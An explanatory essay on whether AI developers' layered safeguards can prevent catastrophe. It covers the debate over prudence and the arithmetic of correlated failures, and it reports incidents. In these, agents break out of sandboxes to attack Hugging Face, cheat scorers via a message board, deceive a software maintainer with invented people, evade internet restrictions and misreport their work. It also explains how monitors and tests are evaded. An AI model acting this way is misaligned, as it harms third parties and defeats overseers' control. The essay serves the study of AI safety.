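# Can AI developers' safeguards be relied on when failure could be catastrophic?

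## What do the two sides claim?

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are working towards AI systems more capable than their makers. Such a system could permanently escape human control or cause human extinction. Anthropic's chief executive holds that this danger is serious and that careful work can make it very small. Critics, who include some of the scientists behind the technology, answer that nobody has shown careful work can do this, and that somebody should before the companies go further.

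### The systems and the safeguards

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. "General" means that the same model can write software, summarise a contract and answer a question about chemistry. OpenAI held back one frontier model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in 2026 because the company needed more time to meet its own safety standards, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

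A superintelligence would be a single AI system far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. It would outdo the best physicists, lawyers and AI engineers, whereas a program that beats every human at the board game Go is superhuman at only one task.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work could design a better machine, since designing machines is itself intellectual work. The better machine could then design a better one again, a process now called recursive self-improvement. Good wrote that people would then have nothing left that they needed to invent, provided the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". But learning the method of control from the machine helps only if people already control it well enough to get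 an honest answer. Even so, as Gizmodo points out, Good's paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

Alignment is the degree to which a system does what its developers and users intend. The word also refers to the training meant to achieve this. If a programmer asks a model to repair some software until it passes its tests, a misaligned model might rewrite the tests instead of repairing the software.

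Containment restricts what a system can reach, however well its training worked. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, on a computer cluster cut off from the outside network, and uses teams of its strongest models to look for ways out. It tightened these arrangements after July 2026, when agents it was testing broke out and attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

Monitoring means watching a system's actions and written reasoning to catch unsafe behaviour. Many models work through a problem in writing before they answer. A monitor can flag a plan to cheat if it appears in that text, but has less evidence if the model cheats without writing the plan down. OpenAI would call such a model less "monitorable". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) classes monitoring as a form of "control", engineers' term for steering a running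 system by watching it and stepping in.

All of these measures are meant to prevent, among other things, a loss of control, in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. For example, a system might copy itself onto computers in a dozen countries, where nobody can find all the copies. The International AI Safety Report, as quoted in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), also counts cases where people could regain control but only at extreme cost. Researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, treat loss of control as a matter of degree. Their scale, which appears in *Signals in the Noise* (2026), runs from "deviation" (some harm, but short of national consequences) through "bounded" loss of control (severe and difficult to contain, but not impossible) to "strict" loss of control, which is permanent and is the subject of the argument over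 prudence.

### The builders' claim

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. His November 2026 essay on how to slow AI development, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out the builders' position (Amodei, 2026). He thinks the risk of disaster depends on what developers do, and he disagrees with people who picture building AI as a throw of dice with fixed odds. In his view, whether someone can use a model to build a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers install and how they test them. Whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully the developers train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. He says nobody can bring the risks to "precisely zero", but the right choices can make them "very small".

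His examples make it plausible that the size of the risk varies with what developers do, but they don't show that the best available choices would make it very small. Similarly, a surgeon's skill affects a patient's odds, but in some operations even the best surgeon loses half the patients.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, made much the same complaint within weeks. Mowshowitz (2026) says Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that good practice will make AI turn out well. He grants that developers can make the risks much worse by blundering, and that safeguards do solve most of the problems with today's systems. But he finds no reason in the essay to expect the same of much more capable systems. Amodei also promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but Mowshowitz finds no explanation of how the company would discover this in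 time. He asks for a better safety case, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

Mowshowitz is right about the text of the essay. Amodei mainly proposes legislation there, so the gap is understandable, but it concerns the very point on which the two sides disagree.

Amodei's claim, though, is about what careful people can achieve if they give themselves the time, not that present safeguards are good enough for whatever comes next. Two months earlier, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers must slow the growth of capabilities so that risk prevention can keep up.

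### The critics' claim

*Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette* (Nautilus, 2023) takes a much harder line. In the essay, Tam Hunt, a lawyer and philosopher, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argue that to control a superintelligence, people would have to explain its choices, predict them, and verify the explanations and predictions. They say that today's systems are too opaque to explain, and that predicting a superintelligence's choices would take an intelligence equal to its own. That leaves only probabilistic confidence, which they argue "is not acceptable" when the stakes are this high. They want companies to bear the burden of proving their products safe.

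Read literally, this standard rules out too much. According to the same passage, people have only probabilistic confidence in mathematical proofs and ordinary software. If even a proof is not certain, no safeguard for anything could meet the standard, and neither could a ban on AI, since bans can fail too. The standard makes more sense if the confidence required rises with the harm at stake, but then somebody has to say how much confidence is enough.

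Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and shared the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for work on the neural networks beneath today's AI. In his 2024 post *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, he called it a simple and indisputable fact that nobody currently knows how to make an AI at or above human level behave as its developers intend. His reasons start with the fact that developers design how a model learns rather than writing its behaviour, and the result is complex and opaque.

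Developers also cannot fully specify what they want an AI system to avoid. Suppose they give the system a goal G and an approximate safety rule S. If the system can easily reach G under every reading of S, no problem arises. If that is hard, the system has to search for a way to satisfy both, and more capable systems are better at this search. It tends to turn up readings that satisfy the wording of S but not its purpose, much as a good tax lawyer does with a tax code.

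Bengio has since grown more hopeful, though he never claimed that a solution was impossible. He told Fortune (2026) that he had felt "desperate" three years earlier. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, recorded in April 2026, he said he was convinced that a safe path exists, through a different way of training models that aims at honesty from the start. He also said that nobody, himself included, can guarantee that the companies' current methods will fail, but he will not accept even a 1% chance of something going "really, really bad".

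Amodei attaches no such figure to his phrase, and plenty of people would call a 1% risk very small. So the two men could agree on the probability of disaster and still disagree about whether to go on.

### The argument for prudence

The critics' reasoning can take many forms, but its core is short:

1. Failure of the safeguards on a sufficiently advanced AI could be catastrophic and irreversible.
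2. Nobody has shown that the safeguards are reliable enough.
3. Where failure would be catastrophic, one should not proceed without such a showing.

Therefore, one should not proceed yet.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to reject a premise. Some reject the first premise. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio, has said that he does not think today's systems pose catastrophic risks, though this leaves open whether later systems will. Amodei does not reject the first premise, since he counts loss of control among the serious risks.

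That premise depends heavily on the failure being irreversible. Engineers have usually made dangerous technologies safer by studying accidents, but after a permanent loss of control, nobody could apply the lesson.

Amodei and the critics disagree on Premise 3, though this is easy to miss because both sides promise to stop under some condition. Amodei would continue unless the company comes to believe that it cannot build AI safely, while the critics would hold off until someone shows that it can. Both rules lead to the same decision when the evidence is clear, but to different decisions when nobody knows whether the company can build AI safely, which Bengio says is the present situation.

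### Three versions of the second premise

People who accept all three premises still want quite different things, because they may hold any of three beliefs about why nobody has shown the safeguards to be reliable enough.

Yampolskiy believes that the safeguards can never be adequate. On the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), he compared a controlled superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, calling it a "perpetual safety machine" that must never fail, however much it improves itself and whoever tampers with it. Even a small annual risk accumulates over time. If a system had a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe each year, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 10% over a century (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰) and about 63% over a thousand years.

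But that calculation assumes that the yearly risk stays the same. If it started at one in a thousand and halved every year, the total would stay below two in a thousand forever. So a long future is not enough to prove Yampolskiy's case. He also needs to prove that no safeguard can reduce the risk fast enough, and he says he has published such impossibility results.

If he is right, waiting would achieve nothing, and people should never build a superintelligence but make do with narrow systems for tasks such as curing particular diseases. In 2023 he and Hunt called for a pause, but by September 2026 he was telling The Great Simplification that a pause is not enough and that the ban must be permanent.

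A second group believes only that the safeguards are not adequate now. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, belongs to this group, though he is often taken for an absolutist. When the host of Clearer Thinking, another podcast, asked him whether superhuman AI would kill everyone, he limited his answer to AI built with anything like modern methods and the present understanding of AI, so his answer could change if those did.

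This version supports waiting, but not indefinitely. Bengio's position fits it well. He thinks he can see a solution, but it is a promising design and not yet a working one. In CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* (2026), he still urged an end to the advance towards systems that developers are not sure how to control.

Amodei accepts part of this when he says that prevention has to catch up, but he would slow down where Bengio would halt. The Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the situation to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Amodei proposes to ease off the accelerator, and Häggström wants him to stop the car. The comparison depends on the assumptions that the edge is close and that the driver will get no warning, which are part of what Häggström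 and Amodei dispute.

The remaining belief is that nobody can tell whether the safeguards are adequate. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that reliable testing before release has become harder, because models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will pass the same tests as one that always behaves well. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that developers could patch every fault they find and think that everything is fine without really knowing.

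Developers should therefore start by building ways to prove that their safeguards work: tests that a model cannot recognise as tests, methods for reading its internal workings, or designs that someone can prove safe mathematically. Waiting helps only if someone uses the time for this work. Better safeguards alone are not enough, because under premise 3 a developer who has excellent safeguards but cannot show that they work is in the same position as one with poor safeguards.

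This version is also the hardest for the builders to dismiss, since it applies even if Amodei is right about how small the risk can become. But it depends on "cannot" meaning "cannot with present methods". If no one could ever show that a superintelligence was safe enough, premise 3 would rule out ever building one, and the demand for proof would amount to Yampolskiy's ban.

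## What safeguards do developers use, and how far do layers add up?

Developers use several safeguards at once so that one can stop what another misses, a strategy engineers call defence in depth. They do not claim that any one safeguard could rule out a catastrophe. Their claim that the risk can become very small therefore relies on the layers' combined protection, which depends heavily on whether the layers fail at the same time.

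### What each safeguard is for

Alignment training is meant to stop a model from attempting harm at all. In the most common method, people rate a model's answers, and training makes the highly rated kinds more likely. In a newer version, a second AI rates the answers using written principles. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, point out that human ratings are only as good as the raters' ability to recognise a good answer. If a model knows far more chemistry than its raters, they may be unable to tell whether its claim about a reaction deserves a high rating. Both methods also assume that a model that behaves well in training will do so in situations its training never covered.

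Training can also teach a model to cheat. Developers often let a model attempt tasks and reinforce whatever earns a high score, so if the model scores well without doing the task, training reinforces that behaviour too. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (2026), OpenAI calls alignment the first line of defence in its guidelines for this kind of training, and advises developers to penalise such cheating.

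Containment limits the damage if a model attempts harm anyway, but it depends on the barrier having no gap the model can find. It also gets in the way of useful work, since a model can't repair a company's software without access to it. Developers therefore loosen containment when they put a model to use.

Monitoring can stop harmful behaviour only if the behaviour leaves a visible trace, the monitor detects it, and somebody responds before the harm is done. OpenAI itself finds that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Monitoring also takes a lot of computing power, roughly 20% of what the monitored models use, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

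Even a perfectly obedient model can do harm if its user wants it to. Shah and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind, treat such misuse separately from misalignment and try to keep bad actors from gaining access to dangerous capabilities. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (2026) describes five practices that developers use to prevent misuse, mainly involving weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. Developers filter the training data so that a model never learns certain things, train it to refuse harmful requests, monitor how people use it, restrict who has access, and test it before release. Testing doesn't prevent misuse by itself, but developers use the results to set the conditions of release and design the other safeguards, so a misleading test could weaken all of them.

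These practices also depend on assumptions. Filtering works only if developers can separate dangerous knowledge from useful knowledge. This is difficult in cybersecurity, where the same skill is used to find flaws to repair and flaws to exploit. Refusals and monitoring work only if a harmful request looks harmful. Limits on access work only if nobody can get the same capability another way.

One such route is to train a second model on the first model's outputs, a process called distillation. The copy may acquire much of the original's ability without any of its safeguards. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports a test of whether attackers could recover a model's hidden reasoning, which is especially valuable for distillation. On average, attacks succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated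 ones. The improvement is large, but OpenAI ran the test itself, and the test covered one step in copying a model rather than misuse in general.

If everything else fails, the developer can try to stop the model. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a system that lets OpenAI cut off a research job's access to its model within 35 seconds of an order to stop. Control Room is separate from the research jobs, so it still works if a job ignores the order. If Control Room breaks down, every job loses access.

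CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35 seconds begin only when the order arrives, after somebody or something has noticed a problem and decided to act. Under the rules OpenAI described in August, the company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the first sign of trouble. Staff should then pause the job unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. So the stop could come about an hour after the first sign, even if everyone follows the rules. CIOL adds that OpenAI has published no independent test of the system and no figures on how often anyone has used it.

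Stopping a model also requires that it still runs on computers the company controls and that the company is willing to stop it. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reports in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that developers commonly promise to halt development if dangerous capabilities appear before the safeguards are ready. OpenAI has paused some of its training twice, both times after a breach. The first pause lasted two weeks in the summer of 2026. The second followed an incident on 20 September and lasted 11 days, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The pauses are good evidence that the company will stop after a warning, but a catastrophe may come without one.

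### How OpenAI shifts its reliance

In its account of 18 November 2026, OpenAI groups its protections into four layers: alignment, sandboxing (running a model in an isolated computing environment), safeguards that block particular actions, and monitoring. It relies on different layers at different stages, and a model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage.

During research, when OpenAI is least sure of a model's alignment, it relies mainly on sandboxing and monitoring. Employees then use the model for practical work. IT之家 reports that at this stage they can give it access to more of the internet and to the company's code and internal systems, and that OpenAI relies more on alignment, system-level protection and live monitoring to prevent data leaks and attempts to get round restrictions. After public release, the model works for people and on computers outside the company,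 and OpenAI depends a good deal on alignment and on controls built into the system around the model.

OpenAI cites the July attack on Hugging Face as the reason not to rely on sandboxing alone. The same month, it described a new model that kept working at obstacles where earlier models would have stopped and gone back to the user. Sometimes the new model looked for ways to act outside its sandbox. A model that tries many times may get past a barrier that would stop one that gives up at once.

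The scheme is sensible because a fully isolated model is of little use. But it makes safety depend more on alignment, which OpenAI says it "cannot yet fully rely on" during research. The model may be much the same on its last day of research as on its first day of internal use, except that OpenAI has now tested it and judged it ready. If the tests were misleading, OpenAI will have loosened the containment that could have limited the damage.

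### The arithmetic of layers

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that everyone recommends layers but nobody works out how much protection each one adds. The calculation is easy if the layers fail independently, meaning that one layer's failure makes another's no more likely. The chance that every layer will miss a dangerous case is then the product of their individual chances of missing it.

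Suppose alignment training, containment and monitoring each independently miss 1 dangerous case in 100. Of every million such cases, 10,000 get past alignment training, 100 of those get past containment, and 1 of those gets past monitoring. Dung and Mai give a more extreme example, in which ten independent techniques each fail 1 time in 10. All ten fail together 1 time in 10 billion, less often than a single technique that fails 1 time in 100.

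But if the ten techniques always fail in the same cases, the combined failure rate is still 1 in 10, so using all ten is no safer than using one.

Real layers probably fall somewhere in between. Most of their failures may be unrelated, but occasionally one cause defeats them all, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Let *c* be the chance of such a cause and *m* the chance that each of three layers misses a case for reasons of its own. The total chance of failure is then

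*c* + (1 − *c*) × *m*³.

With *m* at 1 in 100 and *c* at 1 in 1,000, this comes to 0.001001, or about 1 in 1,000. The common cause makes the combined system about a thousand times worse.

Making each layer ten times as reliable would lower the total probability of failure only from 0.001001 to about 0.001000. Adding a fourth layer would help just as little if the same cause defeated it too. Halving the probability of the common cause would almost halve the total.

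A developer could easily overlook a common cause of this size. When tested alone, each layer would miss about 1.1 cases in 100 instead of 1, a difference that few tests could detect. The developer might then multiply the three accurate miss rates and get a combined rate that is too low by a factor of about 750.

### Repeated attempts

A small chance of failure adds up over repeated attempts, as it does over the years in Yampolskiy's argument. If the chance of failure on one attempt is *p*, the chance of getting through *n* independent attempts without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one failure is

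1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If safeguards fail once in a million attempts on average, a million attempts give about a 63% chance of at least one failure. To keep that chance below 1%, the developer would need safeguards that fail no more than about once in 100 million attempts. A popular model handles a great many requests, and a persistent model may make many attempts within a single task.

The 0.2% in OpenAI's distillation test is less reassuring when an attacker can try many times. If each attempt had an independent 0.2% chance of success, an attacker who tried a thousand times would have about an 86% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, because OpenAI can block an account after a few suspicious requests, which lowers the attacker's chances, and the attacker can learn from each failure, which raises them.

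The formula can also exaggerate the danger. Suppose there is 1 chance in 1,000 that a newly trained model has a hidden flaw that would let it past every layer. However many times people use the model, the chance of a disaster from this flaw never exceeds 1 in 1,000, because the model either has the flaw or doesn't. For this kind of risk, *n* should be the number of models. A developer who ran the same risk with 20 successive models would have about a 2% chance of building at least one with the flaw.

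Most failures of layered safeguards would not be catastrophic. A model that got past every layer during a routine task might only leak a file. A developer estimating the probability of catastrophe would therefore need to estimate how often a breach leads to something irreversible, as well as how often breaches happen.

### What could defeat several layers at once?

If alignment training fails and leaves a capable model with a reason to escape, the model may search for gaps in its containment and try to evade its monitors. A broken pump in a nuclear power station does not look for weaknesses in the backup pump. A containment system that holds in 99 of 100 ordinary cases could therefore do much worse in the cases that alignment training has missed.

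Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, can mislead developers about the model's alignment. They may also overrate the containment and monitoring if the model holds back when tested against them. The layers might still fail independently, but the developers' estimate of how likely each one is to fail would be wrong. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's guidelines tell developers to track how often models recognise tests and to set limits beyond which work must not proceed. That is a reasonable precaution, but it depends on developers detecting this recognition, which a model might not put in writing.

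A monitor can also share the weaknesses of the model it watches. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) discusses the use of AI models to write, defend and test software. Because the models learned from similar material in similar ways, the tester tends to overlook the mistakes the writer tends to make. In an experiment the paper cites, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus collected 48 versions of one program from five AI coding agents running on 23 models, and found that the versions shared many failures. So even a monitor from another company may be less independent than it looks. The paper also cites findings that models make more similar errors as they become more capable, and that a model acting as a judge favours models that resemble it.

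These findings concern mistakes in software and judging, and catching a model that deliberately hides something is a different task. But they make it hard to assume, without checking, that models' errors are independent. Independence will matter more over time, because OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defence against other models. It has a good reason, since a much weaker monitor might be unable to interpret what the model was doing. A developer may have to choose between a monitor capable enough to follow the model and one different enough not to share its blind spots.

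Safeguards that share infrastructure can fail together. If containment and monitoring run on the same computers, a model that gains control of them may defeat both. According to CIOL, the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had exploited weaknesses in research infrastructure that several systems shared. OpenAI says it has since removed potentially vulnerable shared services and redesigned its controls so that one breach does not by itself give access to the internet or to other internal networks. Shared infrastructure is probably the easiest common cause of failure to reduce, because security engineers have long experience with it.

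Commercial pressure can weaken every layer at once, even without a technical fault. A company in a hurry might shorten its tests, spend less on monitoring and release a model early. California has sued OpenAI, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the state's attorney general describing an internal culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. This is an allegation, and OpenAI's two pauses are some evidence against it, because they delayed the company's own research.

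The pressure also affects which safeguards a company chooses. Dung and Mai use the term "safety tax" for what a developer gives up to make a system safe, usually some of its performance. They compared seven alignment techniques with seven conditions that might defeat them, such as a sudden jump in capability or a model that learns early in training to fake good behaviour. Three techniques with a low safety tax, including the human and AI ratings described above, fit easily into today's training but are all vulnerable to the same five conditions. The techniques with the fewest shared weaknesses, including Bengio's proposed alternative, sacrifice the most performance or need the most human labour. So a company that keeps adding the techniques with the lowest safety tax will tend to end up with layers that fail under the same conditions.

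Dung and Mai call their analysis highly exploratory. It relies on argument rather than experiment and doesn't cover containment or monitoring. It therefore gives a reason not to count several kinds of alignment training as separate layers, but it doesn't show that alignment training and containment would fail together.

### How to make the layers more independent

Dung and Mai advise researchers to favour techniques that fail in different conditions, often even over more reliable ones. Suppose a developer already has a safeguard that misses 1 case in 100. Adding a second that misses exactly the same cases leaves the combined miss rate at 1 in 100, while adding one that misses 1 in 10, independently of the first, lowers it to 1 in 1,000.

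Dung and Mai suggest that AI debate and representation engineering are a promising pair of safeguards. In AI debate, two models argue opposite sides of a question before a judge, which might expose a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims. In representation engineering, researchers find the patterns inside a model that correspond to a concept such as honesty, and then adjust them. Representation engineering might miss a model that learned to deceive early on, but it doesn't require a judge who can follow the argument or debaters that don't collude. Both techniques could still fail if the model generalized wrongly from its training to new situations. When Dung and Mai wrote in 2025, they knew of no demonstration of debate in a leading general model.

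Developers can also stop one safeguard from damaging another. If training punishes a model for writing down a plan to cheat, the model may learn to hide such plans from the monitor. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI's guidelines therefore recommend that automated graders not see a model's step-by-step reasoning. The guidelines also recommend records that nobody can alter, so that a model that escapes its containment cannot erase evidence of what it did. Control Room similarly keeps the power to stop a job outside the job.

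Outside assessors can reduce the shared causes of failure that come from within a company. An assessor that does not depend on a product launch has less reason to accept a convenient result, and may use tests that the developer didn't think of. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will examine whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers, whether hard tests can provoke subversion, whether any model has attempted it in internal use, and whether the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable. The answer to the last question would help show whether monitoring would still work after alignment had failed.

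The assessors' independence has limits. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but says they get less than the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, even if it is evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any removal affects its conclusions, so readers will at least know something is missing.

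Some layers can operate outside the developer. *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, recommends measures across society to complement technical safeguards against biological misuse. For example, a firm that makes synthetic DNA can refuse a suspicious order whichever model the customer used, even if the model's developer has neglected its own safeguards. This layer is about as independent as one can be, but it protects against people who need to buy something, and an AI system that had escaped human control might never place an order.

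Developers have to test their layers of safeguards together, because separate tests can't show how often the layers fail in the same cases. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers and outside researchers have begun to estimate the risk that remains when safeguards are combined.

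## How well have the safeguards held so far?

Developers rarely publish tests of all their layers working together, so most of the evidence on how the layers perform comes from things that went wrong. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and a British government institute all found that AI agents they were testing had attacked outside computer systems without permission. (An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser.)

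An incident is stronger evidence about the safeguards that were on at the time. If a model breaks into a company while its filters are off and its internet connection is open, the incident is weak evidence about how well filters and containment work. An escape while containment and monitoring are both running is more serious for the developer, because the safeguards were in place and did not prevent it.

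### Tests with the internet left open

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching its own security tests for similar incidents. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company found six test runs, out of 141,006, in which a Claude model had entered an outside organisation's real systems. The six runs affected three organisations.

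In each test, the model had to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environment, had misunderstood each other about the setup. The models had been through their usual safety training, but Anthropic deliberately ran them without the filters and monitoring that it puts on its public versions.

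Claude Opus 4.7 did the worst damage. In four runs, it took credentials from a real company and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. An unreleased research model broke into a third company's application.

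The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised this in its written reasoning in all four runs but carried on. Mythos 5 noted early that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, but then reasoned that it was in a simulation. The research model, the newest of the three, stopped. Anthropic sees some hope in this progression, but warns that three isolated cases are not an experiment. The company halted its security tests the day it found the first suspicious records, and has promised to monitor test records continuously and check outside suppliers more strictly.

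The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for the British government, had a similar incident on 28 July. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 attempts by seven models at a security challenge. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access. It had also switched off the developers' classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour, to measure the most the models could do.

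In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs (about one in five), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2 in a single run. These figures don't give a rate for ordinary use, or even for other tests. One agent took most of the actions in a single sustained effort, and the runs were not independent, because later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

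In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a public software project, and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, but it says harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance rather than any technical barrier.

AISI admits it misconfigured some tasks, making them falsely appear impossible to complete within the rules. But agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. AISI is now tightening network controls, adding monitoring that can block an action as it happens, and checking that each task has a legitimate solution.

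Neither set of incidents is much evidence about containment, because the models had open access to the internet. Both are better evidence about alignment training, which was in place in Anthropic's tests. AISI had assumed that this training would make it unnecessary to tell a model not to deceive strangers.

### Hugging Face: containment without monitoring

The July attack on Hugging Face is a harder case for developers, because OpenAI had meant to keep its agents off the internet and apart from one another. The company was measuring how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it had tested the isolated environment beforehand, but the agents found flaws in it that nobody had known about.

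METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examined about 1,300 records of the agents' activity, nearly all from 7 to 13 July. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat on the test. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. An unreleased research model accounted for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol for roughly 5%.

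These 700 failures were connected. Once one agent had found a way to do something, the others could read about it, so each success made the next more likely.

The agents were trying to get a good score. OpenAI says that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Most of the agents soon got the right answers by cheating. But they had read online that the scorer would also check how they got their answers, and many joined the attack to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack was unnecessary.

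Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports, citing OpenAI's technical report, that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. Inside OpenAI, they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials belonging to a tool the company uses to monitor its own security. OpenAI says its customers' data and its products were unaffected.

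OpenAI was already using monitors to read models' written reasoning in many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents. But it ran these tests without those monitors and without the instructions and filters that come with ChatGPT. It later found that ChatGPT's usual setup could make models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in the same kind of test, and that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

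This is the best evidence so far that the safeguards work when somebody turns them on. But the figures are OpenAI's own, and METR and Redwood's agreement with the company excluded the question of whether safeguards were effective from their investigation. OpenAI also improved its monitors using what it had learned from the incident, so testing them on the same incident may overstate how well they work. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, a security tool raised an alert about the agents, and the staff on call decided the test could continue.

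OpenAI also found that its training had probably made things worse. During one training run, agents increasingly probed their surroundings for ways to cheat, and some received high scores for it. The company has since locked away the research model and begun training models to stop when a task is impossible. It now requires reasoning monitors whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or testing. In August, OpenAI said that its largest planned training run would stay on hold while it tested the new safeguards on smaller runs.

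### September: both layers running

On 20 September, a model in training at OpenAI had to identify the author of a blog post. It was supposed to have access only to a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it found a way to reach a public chatbot on the live internet and sent it a trial question, then 18 more. The damage was trivial, but the incident matters because OpenAI had containment and monitoring running at the time and had spent the previous two months strengthening both.

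According to OpenAI's account, quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), the company's safety case for the training assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach the internet, and an alert went to a human reviewer. But the run did not stop automatically as it should have, which left staff confused about whether to stop it. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert. If OpenAI's 30-minute rule covered this alert, staff overran it by about two hours.

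Alignment training did not prevent the behaviour either, although OpenAI says the training already penalised it correctly. The company abandoned that model and added blocking controls at two independent layers. It also paused all other training, testing and tool use of its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and attacked its own system to look for more gaps.

The announcement came hours after OpenAI disclosed some older incidents, Condon (2026) reports for the Associated Press in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. During the summer, agents searching US government websites had gone beyond their instructions. Some found keys to government data at the Department of Education, though they collected only public information. Others took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online.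 Transluce, one of the outside assessors that OpenAI later signed up, said agents apparently belonging to OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack an Education Department site. OpenAI has not confirmed this.

A few days later OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal in an interview quoted by Mowshowitz that the model had done worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in internal tests. It was less honest with users about what it had and had not done, and it carried on with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

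The safeguard worked in this case. The company tested the model, disliked the result and withheld it. But GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, so alignment had worsened from one version to the next. That counts against Anthropic's hope that newer models behave better.

Tests before release can also miss failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks whose failures came to light only when staff began to use it. Existing tests had not covered them. OpenAI withdrew the model, wrote new tests based on those failures, added monitoring of whole tasks rather than single steps, and then restored limited access.

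### How long did people take to notice?

| Incident | First known activity | When the organisation recognised it | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | First unauthorised message 12 May; break-in 11 July | 19–20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face; 21 July from OpenAI |
| Claude models in three organisations | April | 24 July | 30 July |
| AISI's security challenge | 25 July | 28 July | 4 August |
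| OpenAI's search task | 20 September | 20 September | Within a week |

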